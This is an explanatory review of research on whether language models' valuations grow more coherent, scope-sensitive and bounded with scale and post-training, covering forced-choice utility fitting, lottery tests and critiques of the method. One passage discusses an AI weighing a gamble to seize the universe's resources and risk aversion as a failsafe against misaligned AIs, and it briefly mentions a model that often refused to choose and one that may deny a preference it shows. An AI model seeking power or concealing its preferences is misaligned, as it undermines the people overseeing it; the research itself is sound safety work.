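# How model scale and post-training affect the coherence and scope sensitivity of language models' valuations

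## What coherent, scope-sensitive and bounded valuations are

Much of what people now ask of large language models involves a choice, such as which treatment to recommend, which supplier to use, or which of two plans would do less harm. Researchers study these choices much as economists study people's. They describe two outcomes to a model, record which one it picks, and repeat this over many pairs. They then use the pattern in its answers to infer its *valuations*, meaning how good or bad it treats each outcome as being. Some studies ask for ratings instead of choices. The term "valuations" does not imply that a model feels or wants anything, and saying that a model "prefers" an outcome means only that it tends to pick it.

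Newer and larger models look more coherent on such tests. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that larger models contradict themselves less when they rank outcomes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and a fixed number of tokens for certain. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and about 7.6 certain tokens, well below the gamble's average payout of 10. The figure was 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6, and the researchers count 9.5 as complete neutrality towards risk. (The fixed amounts rose in whole tokens, so a switch between 9 and 10 registers as roughly 9.5.) The newer models' answers also generally changed less when the researchers reordered the options or changed the response format.

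A larger model can rank outcomes more consistently than the one it replaces without becoming a maximizer, a system that acts to get as much as possible of something and never reaches a point where it has enough. Coherence is whether a model's preferences fit together, scope sensitivity is how steeply its valuations rise with the quantity at stake, and boundedness is whether those valuations ever stop rising. A model can change in any one of these respects without changing in the others.

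### From choices to numbers

An agent (anything that chooses) prefers A to B when it treats A as better. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, starts from two conditions on preferences. *Completeness* requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, and then give up C plus a little money to get A back. It now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Philosophers disagree about how much such arguments prove.

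Completeness requires being able to compare any two outcomes, but it is not obvious that anyone must be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Mazeika and colleagues handle this with a *forced choice*, a prompt that offers two outcomes and accepts only "A" or "B" as the answer. A model that follows the instruction always picks one, so its preferences are complete only because the prompt requires an answer. The researchers therefore ask each question repeatedly, in both orders, and count how often the model picks each outcome. A model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome half the time, which is the right result for a model with no preference.

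By one definition, preferences are coherent when they are complete and transitive. More loosely, *coherence* is the degree to which a model's preferences avoid contradicting one another. Researchers measure it in different ways that can disagree, so a result about coherence is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. One way is to count cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mikaelson and colleagues instead check whether a preference stays the same when the wording changes.

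If preferences over a finite list of outcomes are complete and transitive, we can assign each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. This assignment is called a *utility function*. At this stage, the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. For example, if an agent prefers saving 1,000 lives to saving 100, and saving 100 to saving 10, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit its preferences as well as 5 million, 2 and 1 do.

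Measuring the distances between utilities requires gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then find the lottery between those two cities that the traveller values the same as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If the traveller would instead swap Bangkok for a lottery with only a 1/10 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is at most 1/10, barely above Amsterdam's.

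This calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery L at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on. That is the *expected-utility property*:

U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences meet four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity holds that if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence holds that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with A as a prize is at least as good as an otherwise identical lottery with B in its place. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius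 and Fahrenheit scales differ.

The theorem describes an agent's choices but not their causes, so an agent can meet its conditions without calculating anything. The theorem also puts almost no restriction on the shape of the utility function, and most of what matters about maximizers depends on that shape.

### Three agents who save lives

Three hypothetical agents care only about how many lives they save. For the linear agent, the utility of saving n lives is n. For the logarithmic agent, it is ln n, so every tenfold increase in lives saved adds the same utility (about 2.3), whether from 10 lives to 100 or from one million to ten million. For the capped agent, it is 1 − e^(−n/100), which rises quickly over the first few hundred lives and then slowly approaches 1 without reaching it.

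All of them always choose more lives over fewer, so no list of choices between certain outcomes could tell them apart. All of them choose by expected utility, so all are perfectly coherent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Now offer each a coin flip that saves 10 lives on tails and some larger number on heads, and ask how many lives saved for certain would be exactly as good:

| Lives saved on heads | Linear agent | Logarithmic agent | Capped agent |
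|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 505 | 100 | 79 |
| 1 million | 500,005 | 3,162 | 79 |
| 1 billion | 500,000,005 | 100,000 | 79 |

*Scope sensitivity* is how much a valuation changes when the quantity at stake changes. The linear agent has far more of it than the others. People often have very little with numbers like these, which psychologists call scope neglect. *Bounded utility* is utility that never exceeds a ceiling, however large the quantity of the good, and only the capped agent has it. An *unbounded maximizer* is an agent that acts to maximize a utility function with no ceiling. The linear and logarithmic agents are both unbounded maximizers, since a logarithm rises slowly but without limit.

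The strict sense can mislead in practice. Suppose the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of saving some enormous number and a 99% chance of saving 10. The linear agent gambles once the enormous number passes 99,010. The logarithmic agent gambles only once it passes 10²⁰¹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The capped agent never gambles. In any world of realistic size, the logarithmic agent therefore makes the same choice as the capped one. This matters for language models because Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits models' valuations of quantities very well.

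A valuation that rises steeply with quantity is not necessarily coherent either. A model might rate 1,000 lives far above 10 and still have circular preferences among outcomes of different kinds, or change its choice when the order of the options is swapped. Models can also answer consistently without valuing money linearly. Mikaelson and colleagues varied a dollar gamble's average payout from $10 to $10 million, with the two prizes always 50% below and 50% above the average. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers hardly changed under rewording, was risk-neutral at $10 but would give up about 8% of the average payout for certainty at $10 million. The share Claude Sonnet 5 would give up rose from about 10% to 24%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

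For comparison, an agent with utility linear in the payout would forgo nothing at any stake, and one with logarithmic utility would forgo 13% at every stake. A discount that grows with the stakes suggests a utility curve that bends more and more, but it is far from proving that utility has a ceiling. A preference for certainty itself could also produce this pattern, and the researchers did not try to separate that from a declining value of extra dollars.

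Unbounded utility has a well-known problem of its own, the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, so the linear agent would give up any finite number of certain lives to play. The logarithmic agent values the gamble at 4 lives, but a version with faster-growing prizes has infinite expected utility for that agent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that the philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 for bounded utility, which would avoid the paradox. The paradox doesn't arise in the usual statement of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which covers only a finite list of outcomes, so no outcome's utility can be exceeded without limit.

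Experiments are finite in the same way, so a ceiling may lie beyond the largest number anyone tests. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to value extra resources less and less, gives the example of the utility function 1 − e^(−0.000001w), where w is wealth in dollars. An AI with this function is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so its utility would look linear in a test at that level. Yet the same AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $3.94 million to a 50% chance of any amount, however large.

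An agent whose valuations keep rising with the stakes has more to gain from a gamble for power than one whose valuations level off. Forethought calculates that an AI with an even chance of seizing the universe's resources would cooperate only if offered more than half of them, if its utility rises in proportion to resources. If its utility instead levels off after a few hundred dollars, it would cooperate for a 51% chance of about $394. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes training for risk aversion as a possible failsafe against misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their developers did not intend.

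### The stages that make a chat model

These agents had explicit utility functions, whereas a language model's valuations come from its training, which runs in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. The standard name for the result is a *base model* (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Given a forced choice, a base model predicts which letter would probably come next in a document of that sort, which is a different task from giving its own answer.

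*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on examples of requests and good responses. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rewards outputs that people rate highly and penalises those they rate badly. Safety fine-tuning uses similar methods to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and to take care with sensitive ones. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It produces models with a *reasoning mode*, in which they write out a chain of thought before they answer.

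Developers mix and repeat these stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning on a small set of long worked solutions, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, then fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and then reinforcement learning again.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models answer so consistently because they increasingly compute the expected value, which gives the same number however the question is worded. They support this with the finding that early models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt showed all the fixed amounts together or let the model reason in writing. They also raise the possibility that training for caution explains why the leading models grow more risk-averse as stakes rise. Claude Opus 5 departed from the general pattern by being more risk-averse than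 its rivals and more responsive to what a gamble was about. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. They conclude from these exceptions that scaling does not inevitably make models risk-neutral.

*Scale* means model size or training compute. Companies often keep those figures private, so many studies substitute a benchmark score, which is better called *capability*. Mazeika and colleagues plot their trends against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Whichever measure is used, large released models usually differ from small ones in more than size.

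*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows that models in a single family can differ in much more than size. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The smallest trained on about 5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the largest on 15.1 trillion, and the four in between on 22 trillion. Post-training is "where our recipes differ most across model sizes". For the largest model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models received less supervised fine-tuning and had an extra stage to stop them from looping. The smallest model's training alternated between mathematics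 and coding, and ended with distillation instead of supervised fine-tuning. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the outputs of teacher models.

Distillation also complicates comparisons. If valuations pass from teacher to student along with skills, a small model may partly reflect the preferences of a bigger one. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an on-device model whose base version was itself distilled and which learns from a teacher again in post-training, before a round of reinforcement learning that includes RLHF. The four middle K2-Horizon models share their pre-training text and the recipe for using it, so their base versions come closer to a fair test of size, though their finished chat models do not.

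## Forced choices among 500 outcomes and the trend with capability

Mazeika and colleagues base their claim about coherence on the choices that 23 chat models made between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Anyone can download 18 of the models, and the other five are proprietary. The outcomes are short pieces of text. Some concern "you", such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern the wider world, such as global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth or Japan granting citizenship to a group of AIs.

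Each forced-choice prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Each model answered every question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and the split between its answers was recorded. A model that picked a kayak over a horse in 16 of its 20 answers would have an 80% preference for the kayak.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so at 20 answers per pair, a full survey would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers instead asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total. They began with random pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and estimated a utility for each outcome from the answers. They then added up to 500 untested pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and estimated the utilities again. They repeated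 this step until they reached 8,965 pairs. Close pairs are the most informative because a model's choice between very unequal outcomes, such as $500,000 and $10, is easy to predict. The researchers tested the estimates on random pairs that they had not used to produce them.

### From answers to utilities

The estimates come from a *Thurstonian model*, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), an application of the same forced-choice method to educational theories, traces to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², where an ordinary utility function would give a single number. The language model then behaves as if, at every comparison, it drew one value from each outcome's curve and picked the outcome with the higher value. The probability that it picks x over y is

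P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A program adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the recorded splits as closely as possible.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and the horse a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should pick the kayak 76% of the time. If the means were two apart, the figure would be 92%. If the means were one apart but both variances were 4, it would be 64%. A simpler version of the method, in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), fixes every variance at 1, which halves the number of quantities to estimate. It also calculates each preference from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the two answers, so it doesn't need repeated sampling.

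Fitting this model tests coherence because the means have to lie on a single line. Say the variances are all 1 and the language model picks the kayak over the horse 76% of the time, and the horse over a coffee mug 76% of the time. The kayak's mean must then be two above the mug's, which predicts a 92% preference for the kayak over the mug. If the language model instead picks the mug over the kayak 76% of the time, no set of means can match all three results. The best fit makes the three means equal and predicts 50% for every pair. The more circular a language model's preferences are, the worse its fitted utilities predict its choices.

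### The trends against MMLU

Mazeika and colleagues compare three measures with the models' scores on MMLU, which they use as a stand-in for scale. *Average confidence* is the share of answers that go to the more popular outcome of a pair, averaged over pairs, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. The *cycle rate* is how often a model's preferences among three randomly sampled outcomes form a circle. *Utility fit* is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities correctly predict the more popular outcome.

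| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | GPT-4o | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Cycle rate (correlation uses its logarithm) | −0.79 | about 2.5% | about 33% |
| Utility fit | 0.76 | 92.0% | 50.3% |

The last two columns come from the later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It keeps the main claims of the February 2025 version and adds a limitations section and a simulated model that answers at random. Random answers score above 50% on confidence because 20 coin flips rarely split ten and ten; on average, the more common side gets about 11.8 of them.

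The cycle rates are harder to reconcile. Three outcomes form three pairs, and a model can choose between the outcomes in each pair in eight ways overall, two of which are circular. Random choices should produce cycles 25% of the time, but the paper's coin-flip result, given as a logarithm, works out to about 33%. The text also gives a rate below 1% for the largest models, but GPT-4o's figure works out to about 2.5%. Both versions of the paper cite an appendix for the sampling procedure, but that appendix covers something else. GPT-4o is far from random on any of these numbers, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

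A utility fit of 92% is also easier to reach than it may sound. Random pairs from such a varied list include many that almost any sensible ranking would get right, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike. The measure does not account for how strong a preference is, so predicting a narrow majority counts as much as predicting a unanimous one.

Nor are the three trends independent pieces of evidence. Imagine a model whose choices follow the Thurstonian formula exactly, with three outcomes spaced one apart and variances of 1. If we record a single choice for each pair, about 10% of such triples will come out circular by chance. Space the same outcomes three apart and the rate falls to about 0.03%. The underlying ranking was perfectly transitive both times, and the only change was that the model became more decisive. Part of the fall in cycles may therefore be the rise in confidence measured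 a second way. (Taking the majority of 20 answers makes accidental cycles rarer, but doesn't remove them among near-ties.)

Mazeika and colleagues use confidence as a proxy for completeness, but it is an imperfect one. An agent indifferent between a kayak and a horse has complete preferences over them but scores the minimum on confidence. A low score can mean that a model is indifferent, that it can't compare the outcomes, or that it didn't understand the question. The researchers note that rising confidence alone could reflect randomly arranged preferences, so they also test cycles and fit.

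### Utilities inside models and across them

Mazeika and colleagues used *linear probes* to test whether a model's internal activity represents something like a utility. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They gave a model one outcome at a time, trained a probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility, and checked how well the predictions accounted for the model's choices between pairs. The best probe did little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three Llama models compared. Accuracy was higher in the 8-billion-parameter model and higher again in the 70-billion-parameter one, where it came close to that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

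The probe's input covers only one outcome, so the larger models must represent something about how good an outcome is before comparing it with another. This adds to the evidence from choices, but it does not show that the models use that information to choose. Small models are also at a disadvantage, because the probe has to predict their choices, which are noisier.

The other finding is *utility convergence*, in which models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models' utilities are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They also grouped each model with the four models nearest to it in MMLU score and calculated how much the group's utilities for each outcome differed, on average. This difference had a correlation of −0.98 with MMLU score. However, neighbouring groups share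 most of their members, which smooths the data and makes a correlation look stronger than it would with separate groups.

Noise explains some of the convergence. If two small models had identical underlying utilities but half of the variation in each one's estimates was random error, their estimates would correlate at only 0.5. As models answer more reliably, their measured similarity rises even if their values stay the same. But noise can't explain all of it, because if each developer's models had their own distinct values, clearer measurements would reveal disagreement.

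Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data pushes models towards the same utilities. Similar post-training or distillation from the same teachers could have the same effect. Three of the five most capable models in the comparison are also Llama 3.1 or 3.3 models from Meta. The NeurIPS version adds that the prompts don't specify the starting state of the world. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may put a low value on the news that it has been cured, so differences in utility between models can reflect differences in belief.

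### Objections to the method

In the coin-flip baseline, utilities fitted to random answers predicted held-out choices no better than chance. This answers one version of the objection that utility functions are easy to fit, namely that a fitting program with 1,000 adjustable numbers might find some pattern in any set of answers.

A harder objection is that the pattern could be real and still have nothing to do with value. A program that always picks whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet would score 100% on confidence, have no cycles, and be easy to fit with a utility function, though it values nothing. Coherence tests can't rule out such rules, so the case for calling the utilities valuations has to rest on their content. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the procedure on sets of 136 to 168 outcomes, checks whether an outcome's utility rises with the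 number of people or animals saved, a test the alphabetical program would have no reason to pass. Mazeika and colleagues also offer evidence from the probes and from tests of whether models follow their utilities in lotteries and free choices.

An intermediate possibility is that large models, which are trained on a lot of text about what people want, rank the outcomes by how desirable a typical person would find them. This would make better sense of many items on the list, such as a kayak, which a language model has no obvious use for. It would also help explain why capable models agree. The preferences would still be coherent and might still guide what a model does, but they would be evidence of the model's knowledge of human preferences at least as much as of values it developed itself.

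The utilities also depend on the role that the prompt assigns. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. The 500-outcome results describe the ranking that a chat model gives when the prompt assigns it no character. Even then, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than one does.

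#### Answers that depend on option order

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, so it chose the money in one order and the car in the other. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders and therefore count the model as indifferent, though a critic could call its answers contradictory. As a result, sensitivity to order lowers a model's confidence score but doesn't count against its transitivity.

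The researchers defend the choice in an appendix to both versions. When they raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both. The order effect therefore appeared where the two options were close in value, as expected if always answering "A" expresses indifference. A test that strengthens one option step by step can show how wide this range is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" instead when it had no clear preference. Across many models, utilities also predicted held-out choices much better after averaging. The researchers conclude that models have learned to express indifference by sticking to one letter.

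The evidence supports averaging more strongly than it supports that explanation. A slight, constant bias towards "A" in GPT-4o would also produce the pattern in the money example, because it would decide close choices but not override clear preferences. Averaging would cancel this bias and improve the fit too. For a capable model, it hardly matters which account is right, because both justify averaging.

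A weak model that answers "A" to nearly every question because it can't follow the task gets the same scores as a model that understands every question and is always indifferent between the options. Some of the apparent increase in decisiveness could therefore reflect a growing ability to answer two-option questions at all.

#### No way to say "no preference"

Forced choice also removes the option of expressing no preference, which a model might otherwise choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently depending on the country. It asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference",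 it chose that option in 100% of comparisons.

Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of how the question is put, and that the apparent bias may be too. But indifference doesn't fully explain the four-point results, because an indifferent model should favour each country about equally once both directions are averaged, and GPT-4o didn't. It may have a preference too weak to state when a neutral answer is available. Or post-training may have taught it to declare all lives equal, even if it favours some when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and point out that a model may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly. Offering a neutral option can't distinguish the two explanations, because the model would take it under either one.

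The experiment covers one model and one especially sensitive subject, and it averages ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities. There would be much less reason to expect a neutral answer from GPT-4o on a choice between $500,000 and an asteroid strike. The result therefore weakens claims about how a model trades off one group's lives against another's more than it weakens the evidence for a general trend in coherence. It still shows that a forced choice can make a negligible preference look like a definite one. Conversely, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option, so a refusal looks the same as indifference.

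The two groups also disagree about how stable models' answers are. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 survey questions about values and changed only superficial features, such as the direction of the response scale. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, and when prompts contained typing errors, different option labels, or a lot of unrelated software code.

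These findings are probably compatible. A correlation over a list that runs from coffee mugs to global catastrophes depends mostly on large differences in value, which a change of format is unlikely to reverse. Survey questions about values often involve small differences. If so, a model's rough ranking is stable but its fine distinctions are not, and a high overall correlation is little evidence that any particular close comparison is stable.

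### What a correlation with MMLU shows about size

Mazeika and colleagues describe their trends as effects of scale, but MMLU measures capability, and the larger models in their sample don't always score higher. In their convergence chart, which orders models by MMLU score, Llama 2 13B ranks below Gemma 2 2B and below Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer model with about a ninth as many parameters. A trend across MMLU scores therefore partly reflects the change from older training methods to newer ones.

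MMLU also resembles the preference test in format, since both present labelled options and ask for a letter. A model that has trouble matching letters to options will do badly on MMLU and give erratic answers on the preference test. Some of the correlation could come from this shared skill, which has nothing to do with values. A capability measure based on free-form answers, or a preference test without letters, would help to show how much.

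If the 23 models were independent, a correlation of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.9. The true uncertainty is wider because many of the models belong to the same few families. It also isn't entirely clear which models the trends cover. The text gives 18 open models, while the appendix to the February 2025 version lists 28 that the researchers used for "most experiments". Every model on that list is a chat or instruction-tuned model, so the trends can't show whether coherence was already present before post-training.

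Among chat models released up to the end of 2024, the more capable ones gave more decisive and more consistent answers to this kind of question. This correlation helps predict how the next capable chat model will behave on the same test, if developers keep training models in similar ways. We can't infer from it what would happen if a developer made a model larger and changed nothing else.

The same list of models allows a better comparison, because it includes seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and seven of Qwen1.5, from 1.8 to 110 billion. Comparing sizes within each family would remove most of the differences between developers and generations, though not differences in post-training between sizes. Testing the base versions as well would remove those, if researchers could find a prompt that makes a base model's predictions a fair measure of preference.

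Newer models need testing too. The 2026 papers that reuse the method mostly apply it to other questions, such as what models prefer in education or whether their preferences work as incentives. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are more stable under rewording, which fits the trend but doesn't show whether a 2026 model's ranking of 500 unrelated outcomes contains fewer cycles than GPT-4o's.

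## Lotteries and free choices as tests of expected-utility behaviour

A model could rank all 500 outcomes without any cycles and still value gambles in a way that fits no utility function. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested whether models value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, whether they value some situations as means to others, and whether they name their highest-utility option when answering freely.

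### Valuing a lottery

To test the expected-utility property, the researchers treat a lottery such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" as one more outcome. The model makes forced choices involving the lottery, and the researchers fit a utility to it using the usual procedure. They then compare this utility with the lottery's expected utility, calculated from the fitted utilities of its outcomes.

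Suppose a lottery pays $100 or $0 with equal probability, and the fitted utilities are 0.4 for $100 and −0.6 for $0. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.1. If the model's choices imply a utility of −0.3 for the lottery itself, the error is 0.2. The mean absolute error is the average size of this error over all the lotteries, and it fell as models' MMLU scores rose.

In one respect, this test is stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem derives the distances between utilities from choices between gambles, but the test derives them from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which can give different distances. For example, a model that always chooses by expected utility might have utilities of 0 for $0 and 1 for $100, and therefore 0.5 for a coin flip between them. If its decisiveness followed the squares of these utilities, the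 fitted utility of the coin flip would be 0.25, and the test would record an error of 0.25 for a perfect expected-utility maximizer.

In other respects, the test is easier to pass than it looks, because any model that places a coin flip between two outcomes whose utilities are 0.2 apart will be within 0.1 of the right answer. However, if every fitted utility had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, even a model with the expected-utility property would have an average error of about 0.2 on coin flips. Less capable models give noisier answers, so part of the trend may come from the same rise in decisiveness that lowers the cycle rate.

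Mazeika and colleagues also used *implicit lotteries*, whose probabilities the model has to infer. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should roughly equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner. The error again fell as models became more capable, and its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.676. The researchers conclude that models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula.

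The election is a weak example of this because its outcomes can be so close in value. If a model gave three leading Democrats utilities of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, any set of odds would produce an average between 0.9 and 1.1. A model that valued any Democratic win at about 1 would pass the test without estimating anyone's chances. Events whose outcomes differ greatly in value, such as a risky operation, would be more informative. It would also help to ask the model for its odds separately, because an error could come from unusual odds as easily as from failing to weight outcomes by them.

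### What an average error can hide

People often give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which psychologists call the certainty effect. For example, an agent might subtract 0.05 from the value of any uncertain option and have utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.78 for $3,000 and 1 for $4,000. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, it takes the certain money, because 0.78 is more than 0.80 − 0.05. If both chances are divided by four, it chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Both options now carry the penalty, so the agent switches to the chance of $4,000, because 0.20 is more than 0.25 × 0.78.

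That switch violates independence, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Yet the agent's mean absolute error on these lotteries is only 0.05. Taking absolute values also hides that every error has the same sign, which distinguishes a systematic departure from noise.

Recent models tend to choose sure options over gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when each choice stood alone and the two options had equal expected payouts, six of seven models took the gamble less than 40% of the time, from 14% for GPT-5 nano to 38% for Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. These six took the gamble at least 83% of the time when it paid more on average than the sure option, and at most 11% of the time when it paid less. The seventh, GPT-4o mini, took more than half of the gambles that paid less. A preference for certainty would produce the six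 models' pattern, but so could extra weight on losses, since some of the gambles involved losses.

Testing independence directly would help separate these explanations. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four of the theorem's conditions. For independence, they checked whether a model's choice between two gambles changed when they mixed the same third gamble into both. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble paying $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and checked whether the model switched only once. Models from several families met the conditions more often in reasoning mode.

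However, the prompts for independence and continuity told the model to maximize its monetary gain, which gives each question a correct answer. The results therefore measure models' ability to calculate more than their preferences. Prompts without a stated goal give stronger evidence. On these, Qwen3 4B in reasoning mode switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payout became larger.

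The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. Expected-utility theory can explain this only if the model treats the unknown chance as lower than 50%. A model could therefore pass tests with stated probabilities and still depart from expected utility when it has to infer them. Qwen3's choices also depended heavily on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues asked it to express fear, it almost never chose the gamble.

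*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped Gemma 2 9B's preferences among gambles with three outcomes. The map resembled neither the predictions of expected utility theory nor those of cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people choose under risk. The comparison was visual and used only one set of parameters for prospect theory, so other parameters might fit better.

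### Means and ends

An agent that plans will value some situations for what they lead to. To look for this, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios as two-step Markov processes, each with two starting states, two final states, and a fixed probability of moving from each starting state to each final state.

Suppose that working hard gives a 70% chance of promotion and coasting gives a 20% chance. If promotion is worth 1 and no promotion is worth 0, then working hard is worth 0.7 and coasting 0.2. These numbers form a *value function*, in which the value of each starting state is the average reward it leads to. The researchers looked for the rewards whose value function best matched a model's utilities for all four states. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the mismatch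 stayed high.

The control rules out the possibility that a value function would fit almost any set of utilities, but it doesn't show that models value hard work as a means. People also praise hard work for its own sake, and a model that had learned to rate it highly for that reason would also fit the realistic probabilities but not the unrealistic ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could describe a workplace where hard work hurts a person's chances and ask the model again. If the model valued hard work only as a means, it should now prefer coasting, and its utilities should fit the "unrealistic" probabilities well.

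### Free answers and actions

In their last test of this kind, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead of offering two labelled options. For example, they asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The *utility-maximization score* is the share of these questions on which the model names the option with its highest fitted utility. The score rose with capability and passed 60% for the largest models, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.6%.

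Whether 60% is impressive depends on the number of options, since guessing would score 50% with two and 10% with ten. The other 40% or so of choices aren't necessarily irrational, because the fitted utilities are noisy. If two options have fitted means 0.5 apart and variances of 1, the Thurstonian formula predicts that even a model that follows its utilities perfectly will choose the better one only 64% of the time. The score also treats choosing a painting that is narrowly second-best the same as choosing the worst. Measuring the average utility lost would separate near-ties from real failures.

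The 60% match rate could arise without utilities guiding the answers. For example, a famous painting is likely both to win forced choices and to be the first one a model names, simply because people write about it so much.

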